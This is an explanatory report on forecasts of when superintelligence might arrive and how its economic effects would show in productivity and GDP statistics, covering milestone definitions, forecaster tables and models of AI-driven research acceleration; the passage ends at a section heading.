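# When superintelligence might arrive, and how soon industries would feel it

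## What do "superintelligence" and "economic impact" mean, and how are they measured?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. No system meets that definition yet, though some forecasters now think one could arrive within a year or two. Today's systems already solve famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which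 maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the result as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Economy-wide figures have moved far less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.4 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, compared with an average rise of 2.2 per cent a year since 1947. How surprising this contrast is depends on what forecasters mean by superintelligence and what statisticians count as output. A proof, for example, has no market price, so it adds almost nothing to measured output, however hard it was to find.

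### The milestones

The most familiar term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive work. Definitions differ on which humans and how much of the work. The AI company OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *From AGI to ASI*, by the Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, describes another definition, which compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent.

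These definitions are so loose that people can disagree about whether an existing model is already AGI. Early in 2026, the writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, or came close. A post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra edits, rejected this because the model still could not do various useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit.

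The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has mostly stopped using the term "superintelligence". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a series of narrower milestones instead. An Automated Coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also match the company's best human in what the group calls research taste, meaning judgement about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest forecast, defines the milestone more plainly. A SAR exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human researchers and have no AI.

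Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the general counterpart of the SAR, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's thought experiment, a TED-AI placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, since there might not be enough computing power to run that many copies, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI hardware.

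Superintelligence, in the same scheme, has to do those jobs at a much higher standard. Its lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. If the median professional stands at 0 and the best human at 1, superintelligence starts at 3. (Nobody has a ruler for this. The definition fixes an idea of distance more than a measurement.)

Genewein and colleagues use an even stricter definition. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it finishes in a tenth of the time or less. They also exclude systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as the Go program AlphaGo, so success in mathematics alone would not be enough. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) uses the word less strictly in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, writing of superintelligence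 "that can fully automate AI R&D (SAR)", a milestone that the AI Futures Project places well before superintelligence.

Interest in AI that does AI research goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1985, Ray Solomonoff worked out how this feedback could make growth rates themselves keep rising. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and popularised the name "singularity" for what would follow. The mechanism is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the better AI speeds up the next improvement.

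### Four different dates

Even people who agree on a milestone may be dating different events. A laboratory can build a system, release it, see firms adopt it widely, and only later see output or jobs change. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment, and the start of societal change. They observe that computer scientists usually forecast the capability, while economists usually forecast the economic change. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 could therefore both be right.

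The date a laboratory first has the system is the hardest for outsiders to determine. Even the developer's staff may be unsure of it, because controlled tests measure performance on narrow tasks, while the abilities that matter most are broad. The release date is public, but it can come much later if law, regulation or strategy gives the company a reason to hold the system back. Surveys track how widely firms use the system, but they differ in what they count as use. Changes in output and jobs appear in official statistics after a delay, mixed with the effects of other economic changes.

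Some milestones are tied to one of these dates by definition. The test for TED-AI is what a system *could* automate, so a TED-AI might exist before any firm had replaced a single job. "Transformative AI", another common term, means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so nobody can date its arrival until that change is under way. Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a SAR in 2027 is about what a company could have in its own data centres, not about national income.

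The sequence is not strict, either. A company can use a new model for its own research before anyone outside has access, and a dangerous capability could do harm without wide adoption. Data centre construction counts towards national output as it happens, whatever firms later do with the data centres.

Economists use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology through firms and tasks once it is available. Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, keep improving, and lead to new products and ways of working. Electricity is the standard example, and *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) describes AI as a candidate. Electric motors reached American factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth didn't pick up until the 1920s. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example,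 had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But opening an account is much quicker than reorganising a factory or an insurance office around a new tool, so rapid sign-ups are weak evidence of how quickly firms will reorganise.

Definitions clearly explain some of the disagreement about timing. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability, but the gap looks more like the effect of wording on respondents who had not thought hard about the question. The AI Futures Project describes the second item as all occupations becoming "fully automatable", which is also a matter of what machines can do, and machines that outperform humans at every task should be able to do every job.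 Even when the definition is fixed, Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### What the economic figures count

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity, usually just called "productivity", is real output divided by the hours worked to produce it. Output growth is therefore roughly the growth in hours plus the growth in productivity. From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, the output of American businesses outside farming grew by 2.7 per cent a year and their hours by 0.4 per cent, so productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year.

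Productivity can rise for several reasons, and Sytsma sets out the usual way to separate them:

growth in output per hour = labour quality + capital deepening + total factor productivity

Labour quality is the contribution of a more skilled or experienced workforce. Capital deepening is the contribution of more or better equipment per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and statisticians calculate its growth as what remains after subtracting the other two contributions. TFP growth comes closest to measuring technological progress, but it also includes any errors elsewhere in the calculation.

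Suppose capital earns a third of all income, a common rough figure. If firms give workers 6 per cent more equipment per hour, output per hour rises by about 2 per cent (a third of 6) with no gain in total factor productivity (TFP). A boom in data centres can therefore raise labour productivity without firms becoming more efficient, so a rise in labour productivity alone is ambiguous evidence about AI.

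The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It falls, roughly, when productivity grows faster than real hourly pay. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, real hourly compensation in American business rose by 0.7 per cent while productivity rose by 2.4 per cent, and the labour share stood at 52.7 per cent, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947. Workers can be better off in such a year and still receive a smaller share of output. If AI came to do most paid work, the labour share should change a great deal, although many other things affect it too.

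All of these figures miss part of what AI does. A free chatbot adds little to GDP, however useful people find it. GDP also leaves out what people do for themselves at home. If someone uses a free chatbot to prepare the same tax return they used to pay an accountant $200 for, they are $200 better off, but GDP is $200 smaller until they spend the money on something else. When a product improves and its price rises, statisticians also have to decide how much of the increase is inflation, and if they allow too little for the improvement, they understate real output. Measuring output is even harder for hospitals, law firms and universities, where it is hard to say what a unit of output is.

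Economic measures also miss some investment in things that are not physical. Sytsma compares a company that spends $100 million on a factory with one that spends the same amount developing its own AI model, redesigning its processes around it and retraining staff. The factory counts as investment, but much of the AI project counts as an operating cost, as though it had produced nothing of lasting value. Measured productivity can then stall during the years of reorganisation and rise later, a pattern that economists call the productivity J-curve.

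These omissions could hide a moderate gain from AI, perhaps for years, but are much less likely to hide a very large one. If AI were doing half of all paid office work, the effect would be visible in hours worked, employment and the prices of services, whatever GDP left out.

### Growth rates and levels

Forecasts usually express AI's economic effect as a growth rate, which is hard to interpret because growth compounds. At an annual growth rate *g*, income doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or about 70 divided by the percentage when growth is slow. At 2 per cent a year, a normal pace for a rich country, income doubles in about 35 years. Over 15 years, it doubles at 4.7 per cent and grows tenfold at 16.6 per cent.

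| Growth per year | Years to double | Income after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

"Explosive growth" usually refers to the bottom three rows, 10 to 30 per cent a year or more.

The last column is easier to judge than the first. Few people have an intuition for the difference between 10 and 16.6 per cent growth a year, but income gaps of tenfold or more already exist between countries. Average income in the United States, for example, is more than 100 times that in South Sudan. One can also ask what people would buy with ten times the income, who would build it, and whether there would be enough land and energy. The level of income also shows how much a short burst of growth adds. One year of 15 per cent growth would count as explosive, but if growth then returned to 2 per cent, the economy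 would have grown in that year by about as much as it does in seven ordinary years.

Levels are also less sensitive to measurement errors than growth rates are. If statisticians overstate output by half a per cent in one quarter, the level is too high by half a per cent, but that quarter's growth rate, which American agencies state as an annual pace, is too high by about two percentage points. Published rates can also differ widely, as they did for productivity in the third quarter of 2026. Productivity grew at an annual pace of 4.9 per cent within the quarter, the fastest since 2020, but by 2.4 per cent over the year. An earlier estimate, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, had put the gain over the year 0.3 points lower. Whether the quarter looked like the start of an AI boom could depend on which of the three figures one used.

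## When do forecasters expect superintelligence?

Published forecasts for superintelligence, or for milestones just short of it, range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The earliest come from people who follow the AI companies closely, several of whom changed their dates in November 2026. The AI Futures Project published its revision on 10 November. On 16 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview in which Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Patel now expects it by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait and argued for this view against Daniel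 Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

Larger groups tend to give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who are generalists with strong records of predicting world events. Metaculus, an online platform, pools the forecasts of about 1,900 volunteers. Laboratory leaders give earlier dates. At the start of 2026, Sarma and colleagues counted them among the forecasters who placed AGI one to four years away.

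| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Nov 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, Nov 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Developers do not slow down |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Nov 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027, but "not so far under" | – |
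| Sentinel, Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 | – |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, Nov 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | No substantial slowdown |
| Ege Erdil, Nov 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | – |
| Ege Erdil, Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | – |
| Dwarkesh Patel, Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | – |
| Some laboratory leaders, early 2026 | AGI | Within one to four years | Definitions vary |
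| Metaculus, July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI | Median Sept 2027 (range Sept 2026 to Nov 2029) | Public announcement |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | Median Nov 2030 (range March 2028 to Oct 2036) | Public announcement |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI, as judged by most of the panel | Median 2050 (25% by 2039, 75% by 2065) | If it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | If it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |

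Several of the shortest forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so anyone who expects governments or companies to step in would expect later dates. The panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the overall median is later. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that AGI does arrive this century gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

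Definitions explain little of the gap between the panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is a lower standard than TED-AI, which has to match the top experts. But the panel also requires that the system be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour, which could add a few years, though not plausibly twenty. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and might give earlier dates now.

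### How forecasters arrive at a date

One common method extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can finish. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon" by giving it software tasks and recording how long each takes a human expert. An 80 per cent time horizon of three hours means that the model succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take an expert three hours. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, then:

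months to target = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

In May 2026, METR put the 80 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach one working year (about 2,000 hours) after 9.3 doublings, in mid-2029. Reaching three working years would take about six months more.

Choosing the target horizon is harder than doing the arithmetic. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's August forecast, concede that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doublings will get faster, which can change the predicted date by years.

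The same approach works outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. AI's success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most such tasks at a just-acceptable quality 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. That would greatly affect office work but fall far short of superintelligence.

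The August forecast prefers to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus 1:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Reaching the target would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift, and the evidence for that estimate is poor. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its figure is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true uplift in August was 1.2, the same formula gives a date about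 a year later.

A third trend is revenue. The group estimates that the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The forecaster guesses what revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have, then finds the date when the trend reaches it. Revenue is easier to verify than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than to train models.

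These trends feed into the AI Futures Model, a simulation in which AI also speeds up the research that produces better AI. Forecasters then adjust the output by judgement. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60 per cent. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three trends gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing beliefs.

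### Six answers from one group

In November, Lifland and colleagues used six methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match the recent speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
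| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line method assumes that AI's research judgement will keep improving at its recent pace. This is conservative in that it leaves out any further acceleration, but the recent pace may not last. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements can sustain an intelligence explosion without more hardware. Erdil doubts this assumption and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance of proving true in the next three years.

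The earliest forecast is a median SAR date of February 2027. It starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. The group inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, and kept only the existing model's simulated futures that showed this speed-up in November 2026. Requiring the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May as well gave later dates. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', the model had given a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November a probability of under 4 per cent. The February date therefore rests on outlying runs of a model that was badly wrong about the autumn speed-up, which makes it weak evidence of when SAR will arrive.

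Five of the six methods still point to 2027, but they are far from independent. The labour-uplift method uses self-reports, the automation method uses Anthropic's own figures, and the filtered model uses METR's estimate for Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overrate how much AI helps them, or if the company's recent progress was partly luck, several of these dates are too early for the same reason.

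### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027, which they then considered the most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of it happening, were later because such forecasts have a long tail of late possibilities. Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the scenario, suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

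On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a rebuilt model with later forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was then late 2029. Lifland's was early 2032, compared with his earlier median of 2030 for a slightly stronger coding milestone. Since publishing *AI 2027*, the group has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, were on the fast trend that began in 2024. Both forecasters had assumed that the horizon doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now shortened this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated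 Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, a change based more on his judgement of a single model than on measurement.

The changes in August were smaller and came mainly from adding uplift and revenue to the methods. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder became November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Their ranges were still very wide. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

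Less than three months later, everyone who wrote the November update expected a SAR, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. The change was moderate for Kokotajlo, who had previously given even odds of a SAR before 2029, but drastic for Lifland.

METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, with AI still responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.24. A forecaster who had given 1.7 less than a 4 per cent chance therefore has some reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model, and to revise the forecast less than if the measurement were certain. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks people should have updated months earlier on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their internal progress, though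 he also worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

### How good is the record?

Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts were somewhat closer. Todd predicted faster progress than most, but still expected AI to score only 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what 80 per cent time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year, and every group's median was between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had already exceeded three hours.

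The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd notes that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. The proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November, so both came about 28 years before the median date.

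Company leaders, by contrast, have tended to predict advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed, as did Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent claims, so one in five is not a fair estimate of the leaders' accuracy. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly early, and that advances they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

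Older forecasts have a worse record. In 1965, Herbert Simon said that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. These examples come from the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), which collects failed predictions, so they can't show how often such predictions fail. They do show that eminent researchers have been confidently wrong about short timelines before. Today's forecasters can point to measured trends, which Simon and Minsky could not.

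Forecasts based on trends can also mislead if one input is badly wrong. An influential forecast by Ajeya Cotra predicted spending on AI and the price of computing power quite well, but assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year. The true figure was about 200 per cent, according to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, that is the difference between a 4-fold and a 240-fold improvement.

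The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70 to 90 per cent. A critic in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while by the group's own estimate the uplift to research was only 17 per cent of what the scenario predicted. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Both points are fair, but uplift bears more directly on when AI could take over research, so the overall grade probably made the scenario look more accurate than it was at the time. If the speed-up the group inferred in November is correct, progress is five months ahead of the scenario.

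In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 benchmarks as people who expected it later, so skill at predicting benchmarks doesn't show who is right about superintelligence. A forecaster can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think, as Erdil does, that they are a poor measure of how much progress remains. Forecasters who are right about the technology can also be wrong about its consequences. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, mostly held up, while the political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

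### Surveys and their wording

Surveys of AI researchers were long the standard source for these dates, and their medians hardly moved for years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares a 2016 survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2058, with a 2019 survey, in which the date was 2060. But among people who answered both surveys, the combined date rose from 2062 to 2076. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the date was 2047 in a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

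That survey is now three years old and mainly useful as history. It is also the clearest case of how much wording matters, since nearly identical questions produced medians of 2047 and 2116. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defined the 2047 milestone as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 2116 milestone as the point when machines *could be built* to do the same in any occupation.

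Smaller choices in how surveys are worded and analysed also affect the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which a milestone would have a given probability, and others for the probability by a given year. Such framing changes can shift the result by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Analysts then have to turn a few answers from each person into a full curve and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A date as late as 2116 depends partly on the shape of the curve the analysts choose.

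In one question, the organisers of the newer expert panel asked members what share of the panel would eventually say that a given scenario had come closest to reality. They first reported the answers as if they were the scenario's probability, then corrected the wording after a critic published *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

### Who gets asked

The choice of forecasters affects the answer about as much as the wording does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent. The study had eight experts and ten superforecasters, according to METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), so inviting a few different people could have changed both numbers. In a 2022 tournament,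 experts gave AGI by 2030 a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Superforecasters' usual advantage may come from assuming that the world changes slowly, which has made their forecasts about AI worse.

Polls of specialists have a different problem. They are skewed towards early dates because people who think superintelligence is near are more likely to join an AI company or spend their careers forecasting it. Short timelines also help company leaders raise money, and they strengthen the case for a pause, which the AI Futures Project and Christiano both want. None of this makes a forecast wrong, and incentives clearly don't determine every forecast, since Erdil works at a leading laboratory and has one of the later dates in the table.

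Forecasters also copy one another, often for good reasons. Kokotajlo set his doubling time for coding uplift partly by deferring to Lifland and to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In April the AI Futures Project gave some weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research soon. Sarma and colleagues see the shift to earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models as a stronger signal than any one of them. This is reasonable for the shift over several years, but less so for November 2026, when many people revised their dates within two weeks of reading the same METR report on one company. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be.

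## Could AI that does AI research bring superintelligence within a few years?

It could, but only if AI takes over most of the research and each improvement speeds up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ones. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, probably mostly because of AI. The report shifted many forecasts in November. Nobody has measured whether progress would keep accelerating without more people and compute, and rough estimates disagree on whether it would.

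### How the loop works

A company can improve its models by training them with more compute, or by finding better algorithms and training data. Software efficiency, written *A*, measures what the algorithms and data contribute. When *A* doubles, the company needs half as much compute to reach a given level of capability.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on algorithms. They find an improvement, and the next model is more capable or needs less computing power to run. The same data centres can then run better AI researchers, or more of them, to look for the next improvement. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the added research capacity may only be enough to keep progress from slowing as the work gets harder.

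The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), starting from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation in general:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*L* is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. λ is the return to research effort, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2^λ times as fast. λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the same researchers make progress at 1/2^β of their earlier pace.

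With human researchers, *L* grows only as fast as the company can hire. With AI researchers, *L* is compute multiplied by *A*, since a model that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. If compute stays fixed, the equation becomes:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

Whether growth in *A* speeds up or slows down depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. If λ − β is −0.3, each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

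| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 0 | Same length | 5 years |
| −0.3 | 23% longer | 15 years |

At 0.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than four years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. The formula would stop applying before then, though perhaps only after an enormous gain.

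Ord also notes that this model describes an explosion in labour more than in intelligence. It adds AI researchers without making any of them cleverer. Real AI researchers could work on intelligence as well as efficiency, so the model may understate what they could achieve.

Past progress gives a rough idea of λ and β. If *A* grows at a steady rate while research effort also grows steadily, the two effects in Jones's equation must cancel out, which means that:

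λ ÷ β = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of research effort

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. The ratio is then 1 and λ − β is zero, which is the border between acceleration and slowdown. But the paper also collects estimates of efficiency growth, which range from 1.5-fold a year for the early stage of training in small models to tenfold a year for all stages of training. If research effort still triples each year, the ratio is 0.4 for the lowest estimate and 2.1 for the highest. The historical data therefore don't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

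### What could slow it down

The simple equation leaves out the compute researchers need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and the supply of compute is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies total research effort by only √2, so λ/2 replaces λ. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, the exponent falls from 0.2 to −0.2, and each doubling takes 15 per cent more time than the last instead of 13 per cent less.

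Compute limits research less if good researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by choosing them better. Cunningham and colleagues review an attempt to estimate how much they can do this from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but the results were inconclusive. Companies can also loosen the limit by buying more compute as their revenue grows, though more slowly than software can improve.

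AI could still improve very quickly even though each new model takes time to train. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in practice a company must design and train a model before using it to build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time". If it can't fall below some minimum, there can be no singularity, however large the gain from each generation. But if each generation took three months and made software four times as efficient, efficiency would grow 256-fold a year, fast enough to transform AI within a year or two.

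Ord expects growth in any intelligence explosion to accelerate while AI shortens each round of improvement, continue at a fast but steady rate once the rounds can get no shorter, and level off as the improvements run out. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of human-paced progress into each year. So arguments that a singularity is impossible do little to rule out superintelligence within a few years.

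Research judgement is the hardest obstacle to quantify. AI may improve the parts of training where results are quick to check and leave the rest to people. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training has two necessary processes that each use half the compute. If AI cut the compute for one to zero but couldn't improve the other, training would still need half as much compute as before. Some parts also have ceilings. Low-level code that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Choosing a new architecture has no such obvious ceiling, but the results are harder to check, so AI is likely to help less with it.

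### METR's assessment of Anthropic

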